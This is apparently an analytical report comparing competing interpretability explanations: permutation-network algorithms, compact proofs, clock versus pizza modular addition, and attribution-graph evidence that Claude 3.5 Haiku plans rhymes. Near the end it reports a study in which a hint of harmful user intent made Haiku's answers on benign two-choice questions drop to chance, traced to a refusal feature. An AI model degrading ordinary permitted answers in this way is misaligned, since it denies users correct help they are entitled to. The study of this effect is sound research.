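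Supporters also recommend ACH for teams, because a matrix can show colleagues where they disagree and make the argument less personal. There is little evidence for this. Convertino and colleagues studied nine groups of three students using a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every group, but was weaker in groups whose members started with different beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the study can't show whether the matrix helped. It does suggest that Heuer was right to recommend bringing together people with different perspectives.

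ACH is easier to defend as a record that other people can check. Heuer wanted the matrix to leave an "audit trail" showing what the analyst considered and how they reached their conclusion. In the tribes experiment, however, only 16 of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that matched their own revised matrix, and 24 applied their ratings inconsistently. In the group without ACH, 16 analysts gave reasoning that could be compared with their conclusion, and in all 16 cases the two matched. Fourteen of the 25 analysts in that group had drawn a similar matrix without being told to.

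An inaccurate record can still be useful if it lets a reviewer find the inaccuracy. Dhami, Belton and Mandel could count these mistakes only because the analysts had written down their ratings and conclusions. ACH users were also much more likely to check how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions (15 of 25, against 1 of 25), which gives a reviewer more to examine. None of the trials measured whether reviewers catch more errors with a matrix than with an ordinary report, although that would be the natural way to test this defence.

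The improvement in judging which evidence is useful may also matter more outside these experiments. The analysts in the tribes task already had all the evidence they would get, but a researcher deciding which ablation to run next needs to know which one would best separate the hypotheses. Heuer thought ACH could guide that kind of choice. The researcher could give each possible experiment a row in a matrix and compare the hypotheses' predictions for it, without relying on a count of inconsistencies to choose between them.

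## Three explanations of one small network, compared by competing hypotheses

In 2023 and 2024, three research teams studied the same kind of small neural network, trained on the same mathematical task, and each explained it differently. The network has only 14,400 possible inputs, so anyone can test it on all of them. The teams agreed that it gave the right answers but disagreed about how it computed them, which makes their dispute well suited to analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

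### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges objects, and there are 120 ways to rearrange five objects in a row. Carrying out one permutation, y, and then another, x, has the same effect as a single permutation, called the product xy. The order can change the result. If we swap positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3, the object that started in position 1 ends up in position 3. If we make the swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in position 2. Every permutation also has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call a collection of operations that combine and reverse in this way a group.

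The network receives x and y and has to pick out xy from the 120 permutations. It gives each candidate answer z a score:

score(z) = bias(z) + the sum, over all neurons, of u(z) × ReLU[l(x) + r(y)]

Each neuron has its own l, r and u. The left embedding l and the right embedding r are tables with a number for every permutation. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, and u determines how much the neuron then adds to each answer's score. A typical network has 128 neurons. During training it first memorises the training examples, and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Explaining the network fully requires showing why the numbers in l, r and u produce the right answer.

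All three explanations use some group theory. The 24 permutations that leave the object in position 5 where it is form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another. The remaining permutations divide into four more sets of 24, according to where they move that object. These five sets are the subgroup's cosets.

A representation assigns each permutation a square matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. The sign representation uses 1 × 1 matrices, +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for one made of an odd number. We can picture a larger representation by placing four objects at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Every way of rearranging them is then a rotation or reflection of three-dimensional space, and so has a 3 × 3 matrix. Five objects need five points in four dimensions, all the same distance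 apart, and the resulting 4 × 4 matrices make up the standard representation. The permutations of five objects have seven basic representations, which can be combined to build all the others.

### Three accounts of the network

**Matrices.** Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up the matrices of x and y, multiplies them, and compares the result with each candidate answer. Writing ρ(x) for the matrix of x, the score of z would be

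trace of ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If z is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

In their main network, the embeddings consisted almost entirely of the sign and standard representations. The output scores correlated at 0.509 with the traces for the sign representation and at 0.767 with those for the standard one, and the two sets of traces together explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The team also recovered the matrix of the product from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the part of the hidden layer corresponding to the product's standard matrix raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for guessing.

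**Cosets.** Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Across 128 networks, they found that nearly every neuron's l and r were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup. One of their examples is checking whether the product moves the object in position 5 to position 1. This happens only when y moves the object from position 5 to an intermediate position and x moves it from there to position 1.

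| Middle position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(y), if y moves the object in position 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| l(x), if x moves the object here to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the two middle positions are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays inactive. If y moves the object to position 4 but x moves the object in position 2 to position 1, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron activates. An active neuron therefore rules out one possible move. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. There are 25 possible moves (five starting positions and five final ones), and knowing which of them the product makes is enough to identify it.

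**Point sets.** The third account comes from *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Wu and colleagues who disputed the patching illusion). They noticed that the matrices of a representation can permute a fixed set of points, as those of the standard representation permute its five evenly spaced points. They proposed that the network has a neuron, or a group of neurons, for every pair of points in such a set, and that all these neurons measure the points along the same direction. This gives each point a number, p₁ to p₅. In the coset example, the numbers would be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

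For the standard representation, their formula amounts to giving each candidate answer a penalty:

penalty(z) = the sum, over k from 1 to 5, of ReLU[p_g(k) − p_k], where g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

The permutation g measures how far z is from the right answer. If z = xy, g moves nothing, every difference is 0, and there is no penalty. If z is wrong, g moves at least two points, so when the five numbers are distinct, some differences are nonzero. Because the differences add up to 0, at least one of them is positive, and z receives a penalty. For example, if g swaps the points numbered 4 and 2, the differences are −2 and 2, and the penalty is 2.

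Unlike the coset account, which describes neurons one at a time, this account specifies how they work together. It also implies that the right answer scores higher by the same margin for every x and y, because the penalty depends only on g.

### Rating the evidence

The ACH matrix below is original to this report, and none of the three teams used the technique. If an account were right, we would expect the evidence marked "fits" and be surprised by the evidence marked "conflicts". A dash means that the account, as published, gives no reason to expect the result or its opposite.

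| Evidence | Matrices | Cosets | Point sets | Separates the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's weights concentrate on one representation | Fits | – | Fits | Partly |
| Output scores correlate with the traces | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Neurons are nearly constant on cosets | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Yes |
| Ablating the parts identified ruins performance | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
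| Swapping the left and right embeddings ruins performance | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Reversing the sign of one embedding ruins performance, but reversing both does not | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss | – | Fits | Fits | Apparently |
| Networks learn some representations more often than others | – | – | Fits | Yes |

The correlation with traces is weaker evidence for the matrix account than it looks. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. The score for z is therefore one less than the number of objects that xy and z move to the same position. A network that counted the cosets that xy and z share would rank the answers identically. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

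Recovering the product's matrix from the hidden layer is less persuasive for a similar reason. The output scores are weighted sums of the hidden activations, so if the scores follow the traces, a researcher can work backwards to the matrix even if the network never multiplied anything.

The ablations don't distinguish between the accounts because both teams removed or kept much the same weights. When Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that did not concentrate on cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. But the remaining neurons also concentrated on representations.

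The sign reversals fit the matrix account because (−A)(−B) = AB, while (−A)B = −AB. Reversing the signs of both embeddings leaves the product unchanged, and reversing one negates the scores, so the right answer comes last. In the coset account, reversing one embedding stops the numbers from cancelling. Swapping the embeddings should cause errors under any account, because the order of multiplication matters.

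The absolute-value result seemed more informative. Stander and colleagues predicted it, because a neuron that responds to negative totals as well as positive ones detects cosets better. They called it a "very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict. In the point-set account, the positive and negative differences are equal in total, so using absolute values doubles every penalty.

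Constancy on cosets is the only evidence that conflicts with any of the accounts. In the matrix account, a neuron could use any combination of a matrix's entries, and most combinations are not constant on any coset. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups for the best match to each neuron, and a search that broad would produce some weak matches by chance. But the variation within cosets was typically less than a millionth of the total, too little for chance to explain.

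Each neuron concentrates on a single representation, which counts slightly against the coset account. Wu and colleagues point out that a function can be constant on cosets and still mix several representations, so cosets alone don't explain why each neuron concentrates on one.

The last row concerns a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues could not solve. They trained 50 networks and expected representations with smaller matrices to be more common. But the networks learned the standard representation much more often than the "sign-standard" one, although both have 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest set of points is 5 for the standard representation and 10 for the sign-standard. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of points, so the standard representation would take 25 neurons and the sign-standard 100. The six-dimensional representation would need 400, and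 none of the 50 networks learned it.

This evidence is weaker than a successful prediction, because Wu and colleagues already knew the frequencies. Some networks also learned a five-dimensional representation whose complete circuit would need 144 neurons. If those networks had the usual 128, they can't have had the complete circuit. The number of points also equals the number of cosets of a matching subgroup, so a supporter of the coset account could try a similar explanation.

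An analyst who filled in the first two columns in early 2024 would have found one conflict for matrices and none for cosets, and so would have chosen cosets. With the third column added, cosets and point sets tie if the analyst counts only conflicts.

### The same interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues wrote that they became confident in the coset account only after performing causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the group formed by these numbers are the whole group and the one containing only 0. This leaves no useful cosets, so the networks can't use the coset method and could serve as null models.

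The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of either one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
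| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network, including the absolute value, which lowered the loss in both. Swapping the embeddings ruined even the addition networks, where order does not matter (3 + 5 = 5 + 3), because the networks had learned different left and right embeddings.

This is the decisive finding about the interventions, because a result that appears both in networks that might use cosets and in networks that can't is weak evidence for cosets. So the absolute-value row should no longer count for much against the matrix account, especially since Chughtai and colleagues regard modular addition as a case of their own algorithm.

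The control does not refute the coset account. The interventions could have produced strong evidence against it, for instance if reversing both signs had ruined accuracy, but they did not. The matrix account also does not explain constancy on cosets. The best evidence for the coset account was the original observation about the weights, which was available before the interventions.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

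Wu and colleagues also tested the accounts with compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Researchers can establish a small network's accuracy by trying every input. If they understand how the network works, they should be able to guarantee much of that accuracy with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

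Gross and colleagues first tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers pay most attention to the largest number and copy it. Testing all 16.8 million inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and showed an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3%. A proof that used more of the explanation needed about 2 million but guaranteed only 70.2%. The guarantee fell because the proof had to assume that anything the explanation left out would lower accuracy as much as possible.

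For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

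Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network. If the real network's scores could reduce that lead by at most 7, the right answer still wins by at least 3. If they could reduce it by 12, the program can't guarantee a correct answer on that input, although the real network may well give one.

The program is valid whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can't produce a guarantee above the network's true accuracy. The point-set account also saves time in the second step, because its idealised network has the same margin for every input and the program only has to check one input.

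They applied this to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network and confirmed an average accuracy of 100%. The program based on the point-set account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 50.4%. The program based on cosets could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network.

The average of 50.4% combines two very different sets of networks. In 55 networks, the weights fitted the point-set account, and the average guarantee was 91.7%. The other 45 contributed almost nothing to the average. In some of these, the neurons did not all measure the points along the same direction, and in others, neurons for some pairs of points were missing. Wu and colleagues discovered many of these departures by investigating networks for which the proof had failed, so the 91.7% describes how well the account does where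 it applies. It applied less often for some other mathematical groups, such as the even permutations of five objects, where 78 of 100 networks did not fit.

The time saved is also modest, and the 0.75 seconds does not include the time spent finding the points and directions in each network. But speed matters here mainly as a check on understanding. Someone who doesn't understand the network at all can get a perfect guarantee by trying every input, while a good guarantee from a faster program shows that the explanation captured something real about the weights.

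A weak guarantee is much less informative, because the program has to make pessimistic assumptions about everything an explanation leaves open. Small discrepancies can add up to a large worst case even if they nearly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues found that this could reduce a guarantee to nothing. The coset account leaves a lot open, including exactly which values the neurons should take on each coset and what the bias does.

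Turning an informal explanation into a program also involves choices. Wu and colleagues made these choices for the coset account while proposing a rival to it, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A better program for the same account might improve on the 0%, so they describe the account as a partial explanation and don't treat the result as a refutation.

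Interventions have the opposite weakness. A failed prediction can be strong evidence against an explanation, but when a prediction succeeds, several other explanations may have predicted the same result.

### An explanation missing from the list

Before Wu and colleagues published their account, researchers were choosing between two explanations of the network, one based on matrices and the other on cosets. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) could have helped them notice that the trace correlations and sign reversals fitted both, but it could not have produced Wu and colleagues' explanation. The list of hypotheses came from outside the method, as it did in most of the ACH experiments.

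The published accounts also weren't true alternatives. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's embedding fits their description exactly when it both concentrates on one representation and is constant on cosets. Each earlier team had found half of this pattern. Chughtai and colleagues did not discuss cosets, and Stander and colleagues treated the concentration as a by-product of cosets. Analysts can merge hypotheses in the fourth step of Heuer's procedure, but they can't tell from the matrix when two hypotheses belong together or what the combined version should be.

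Wu and colleagues reached their account by examining what was still unexplained. They started from the observation about representations, borrowed a relation between input and output weights from earlier work on modular addition, confirmed that it held, and looked for structure in the remaining numbers. Their attempts at proofs then exposed gaps they might otherwise have missed. All 100 networks, including the 45 that the new account does not fit, showed both patterns the earlier teams had reported.

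An analyst could add this kind of search to ACH by listing what each hypothesis leaves unspecified. In early 2024, the list for the matrix hypothesis would have included how ReLU could multiply matrices, and the list for the coset hypothesis would have included the choice of values and the purpose of the bias. These gaps would not have given the analyst the answer, but they would have been reasons not to treat the better of the two hypotheses as complete.

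### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute arose over networks that perform modular addition. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained one such network with what researchers now call the clock algorithm. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network with fixed attention seemed instead to average the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle, and then identify which slice of the "pizza" contains that point.

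For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the two algorithms give these scores, where w depends on how the numbers are spaced around the circle:

clock: cos[w(a + b − c)]

pizza: |cos[w(a − b)/2]| × cos[w(a + b − c)]

Only the pizza score depends on the distance between a and b. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a pizza network using this circle alone can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks get round this by using several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

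This difference gave them a more diagnostic test than most of the evidence about permutations. With a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, but the clock formula explained about 75%. The 84.8% that Chughtai and colleagues reported for their traces would have been more informative if they had also reported the figure for a rival formula.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether there were ever two algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they trained hundreds of networks and also examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both released networks, the inputs to a group of hidden neurons formed the same filled disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does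 not occur naturally in practice".

Their mathematical argument assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, which excludes the clock. The conclusion therefore depends on their evidence that real networks satisfy this assumption. Zhong and colleagues had measured a large difference in how much the two networks' scores depended on the distance between a and b, so even if both networks use the same algorithm, they must differ in some details.

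*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already tried to unite the clock, pizza and coset accounts. It defines an "approximate coset" as a set of numbers that are close together once the circle is re-spaced to match a neuron. Approximate cosets exist even when the modulus is prime, so the networks trained on addition modulo 53 would not be a null model for this broader account. But the broader account also rules out less. McCracken and colleagues proved that any first-layer neuron with the expected wave shape activates on an approximate coset, so we can't tell from finding one whether a network uses the clock or the pizza.

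In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) extend the matrix account to multiplication modulo 165, where many numbers have no inverse, so the usual comparison with ρ(z⁻¹) is impossible. They divide the numbers into eight classes, each of which forms a group. Modulo 15, for example, one class is {3, 6, 9, 12}. Here 6 acts as 1 normally does, and 3 is the inverse of 12 because 3 × 12 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. They propose that the network first identifies the class of the answer and then applies the matrix method within it.

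They found that the embeddings were organised by class, that attention treated the classes differently, and that the traces explained a large share of the output scores. The first two findings support the division into classes, but the third is weaker evidence that the network multiplies matrices within each class, because all three explanations predicted the same correlation in the permutation networks.

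## Attribution graphs of a language model, and the assumptions behind one reading

Researchers could test the permutation networks on every possible input. Nobody can do that with a commercial language model, so Anthropic developed a way to diagram what its models do on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these diagrams, called attribution graphs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues use them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their graphs suggests that Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Software calculates most of each graph, and researchers then interpret it.

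### From activations to a diagram

The method starts with a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the model's MLPs. Whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the computation itself. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

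predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = the sum, over layers k from 1 to ℓ, of D(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here a(k) lists the strengths of the features in layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions they add at layer ℓ. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises using many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

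Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly but without great confidence. The replacement chose the same next token only half the time. They therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

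With the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect of feature s on feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The weight covers every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. Suppose a "rabbit" feature receives +3 from a rhyme feature, +1 from a carrot feature and −1 from an error node. Its total input is 3, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. These numbers are invented, but every arrow in an attribution graph represents a contribution of this kind. The arrows show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model's attention moved it.

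Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output through all paths, keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence, and then prunes the arrows between them. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary". For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a looser one left 236.

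People then label the remaining features by reading text that activates them strongly and text that activates them weakly, and by looking at which output tokens they promote. They also combine related features into "supernodes". In one graph, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different ways, and the researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, and they describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective".

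Finally, the researchers intervene in the original model, suppressing or strengthening a supernode to see whether the effects match the graph.

| Step | What software calculates | What researchers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Train the transcoder | Features and their directions | How many features to allow, and how heavily to penalise their use |
| Correct it for the prompt | Error nodes and attention patterns | To leave the attention patterns unexplained |
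| Draw the arrows | Effects between active features | Which output token to explain |
| Prune | Each node's influence | How much influence to keep |
| Label the features | Example texts and promoted tokens | What each feature means |
| Form supernodes | Effects between the groups | Which features belong together |
| Intervene | Changes in features and output | Which features to change, where and how strongly |

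Some successful interventions are less informative than they look. If the graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free", and that the real test is the effect on C and the output. They also chose the strength of their interventions by trial, often pushing a feature well below zero because switching it off did too little. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

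### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku could have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to fit.

The team expected the model to improvise. But when they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found important features at the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which then activated features at the end of the second line that promoted the word "rabbit". Because the researchers had expected something else, confirmation bias probably doesn't explain why they first noticed this pattern, though it could have affected how they followed it up.

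They ran three main kinds of intervention:

- **Suppressing the plan:** with the "rabbit" features suppressed at the newline, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- **Moving the intervention:** they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", trying each token in turn. This changed the final word only when they did it at the newline.
- **Injecting a word into other poems:** they added "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, Haiku ended the line with the injected word.

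The first experiment is the most persuasive because the "rabbit" features were already active, and suppressing them changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. The graph for "like" had also shown "rabbit" features promoting comparisons, which fits the change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit".

The 70% is a large effect but weaker evidence about what Haiku normally does. After a line ending in "light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The experiment shows that a feature at the newline can determine a word several tokens later, even when that breaks the rhyme. One of the published examples for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the injected features may represent the animal as well as the word.

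### Six assumptions behind the rabbit

To apply the CIA's key-assumptions check, we can write the judgment as "Haiku chooses 'rabbit' at the newline and writes the second line to reach it". This judgment depends on at least six assumptions.

| Assumption | What would make it fail | How far the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement model works like Haiku | The same intervention has different effects in the two | Partly, by intervening in Haiku and comparing models in general |
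| The "rabbit" features stand for a planned last word | They are just as active when rabbits are only the topic | Partly, by suppressing and injecting them |
| The explanation can leave out how attention works | The choice of rhyme depends on what Haiku attends to | The graph can't test this |
| The newline has a special role in planning | Unrelated features also have their greatest effect there | Partly, by moving the intervention to other tokens |
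| Strong interventions reveal normal behaviour | They work through a pathway that is usually idle | They acknowledged the problem and suggested reasons for needing extra strength |
| The couplet is typical | Haiku improvises most of its rhymes | Partly, by studying other poems |

On the first assumption, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the ablation, so the graphs are a fairly good guide on average. But when they made the same change in the 18-layer model and its replacement, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes was about 0.8 after one layer and fell with each further layer. Longer chains of features are therefore less reliable than single arrows.

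Cross-layer transcoders may also shorten the chains. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced the network's multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers, and the penalty on active features encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example in their own work. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over many layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. The rhyme interventions support the claim that the newline features affect the last word, but they don't confirm all the steps in between.

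The last assumption is that the published cases are representative. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not have planned the other poems, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Without knowing which, we can't infer that Haiku usually plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues fairly describe their cases as "existence proofs".

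The researchers chose their labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of interventions, which prevented them from relabelling a feature to suit a disappointing result. This precaution doesn't help if the original label was wrong, and they did not preregister their hypotheses or compare methods blind.

### The same couplet in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku, so they have looked for rhyme planning in models whose weights they can download. These studies can show whether planning is common and whether the interventions are good tests of it, but they can't settle what Haiku does.

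Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two conditions for a planning feature. It must promote a particular future word, and suppressing it must change the next token and at least one other token before the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. They gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features met both conditions. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so Gemma seemed to be improvising.

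The conditions for counting something as a plan are strict. A feature could fail them if it represented only the rhyming sound, or if it influenced the last word without affecting the words before it. Nainani and colleagues also used autoencoders trained on a different version of the model, so the autoencoders may have missed something.

The conditions can also be too lenient. The team applied them to 60 programming problems that Gemma could solve and classified 24 of them, 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. One solution classified as planned used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The team traced the plan to write the "2" back to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the instructions. Gemma had apparently not yet read what to find at that point, so the feature could hardly have represented a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature did change the answer, but we would also expect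 that if it merely helped Gemma process the instructions.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found signs of planning in 23 open models, including some with only 1 billion parameters. They objected that Lindsey and colleagues had relied on a few persuasive examples from one closed model. Their own method is simpler and needs no transcoder. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines. To change a rhyme, they took the difference between two families' averages and added 1.5 times that difference to the model's activations at a single token, either the newline or the last word before it. One model had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the intervention, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

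The change of rhyme alone has little diagnostic value. If the intervention makes the model treat the first line as ending in "-ight", a model that improvises will also end the second line with a word like "light". The change in the middle of the line is more informative, because improvisation doesn't predict it. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of each couplet and asked each model to supply the missing last word. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. That could partly reflect the topic, since a line about birds might end in "sing" anyway, but they also ran the test on couplets whose rhyme they had changed.

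Evidence for the newline's role is weaker in open models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this signal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that strengthening rhyme features changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but found little sign that these models wrote the rest of the line to suit the rhyme.

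*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested what can be learned by moving an intervention to different token positions. In all seven settings, intervening on the planned-word features worked at only one position. However, unrelated directions also had their greatest effect at that position, which was close to the word the model was about to write. An intervention that works at only one token is therefore not good evidence that the model plans at that token. Interventions at the newline had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 generated lines.

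By the study's estimate, these models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku, and larger models may plan more. Proximity to the output also can't explain why the effective position in Haiku was the newline, which is some distance from the rhyme. But the result suggests how researchers with access to Haiku could make the original experiment more convincing. They could inject features unrelated to rhyme and check whether those also work best at the newline.

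### Eliminating explanations for a wrong answer

The rhyme study began with two explanations, planning and improvisation. In November 2025, an investigation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* compared explanations more systematically. Goel and colleagues gave Haiku 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

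They considered three questions in turn:

1. **Did Haiku mistake the wrong answer for the right one?** If so, a feature they had labelled "correct answer" should have been more active on the wrong one. In about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right one.
2. **Did Haiku select the right answer and then reverse it?** If so, the attention heads that select answers should still have attended more to the right one. They often attended more to the wrong one, which ruled out a reversal at a later stage.
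3. **Did refusal features interfere with the selection?** Suppressing a single feature, which they labelled "refuse and redirect", restored accuracy to 93%.

The 93% in the third test doesn't by itself distinguish interference from a late reversal. If the refusal feature had triggered a reversal near the end of the network, suppressing the feature would also have restored the right answers. Goel and colleagues also ran a narrower experiment that suppressed the feature only where certain heads used it to compute what to attend to. This restored the right answers equally well, which would not be expected from a late reversal.

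They also ruled out an obvious version of the interference explanation, in which the refusal feature acts directly against the "correct answer" feature. The interaction between those two was negligible. The refusal feature interacted strongly with features that detect harm, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features, which served as a basic null model.

If harm detection makes the heads avoid the right answer, suppressing it on that answer should restore accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening it on the wrong answer did raise accuracy, to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that several harm features may contribute to the effect, or that the features they identified may not capture all of the computation. They report the asymmetry as unresolved and ask readers to treat the whole study like preliminary results a colleague might share at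 a lab meeting.

Haiku's accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. If Haiku had recognised the right answer and consistently withheld it, accuracy would have been close to zero. The result is therefore consistent with an explanation in which competing signals scramble the choice, although deliberate reversals on half of the questions would give the same figure.

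The original method could not have supported this analysis, because its graphs hold attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give a multiple-choice question as an example of this failure. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)" but did not show how Haiku had identified the right option. Goel and colleagues made progress by studying how features affect attention.

### Replacing the human labeller

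Annotating a graph by hand takes a researcher an hour or two. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, which builds the graphs for open models, but users still had to label and group the features themselves. Two teams have since tried to automate this.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a model's own MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. The system records which input tokens made each neuron active and which output tokens the neuron made more or less likely. It then groups neurons with similar records, and language models write descriptions of each group. To score a description, another language model uses it to predict the group's record, and the system measures how well the predictions correlate with the actual record. OpenAI scored its neuron labels in much the same way.

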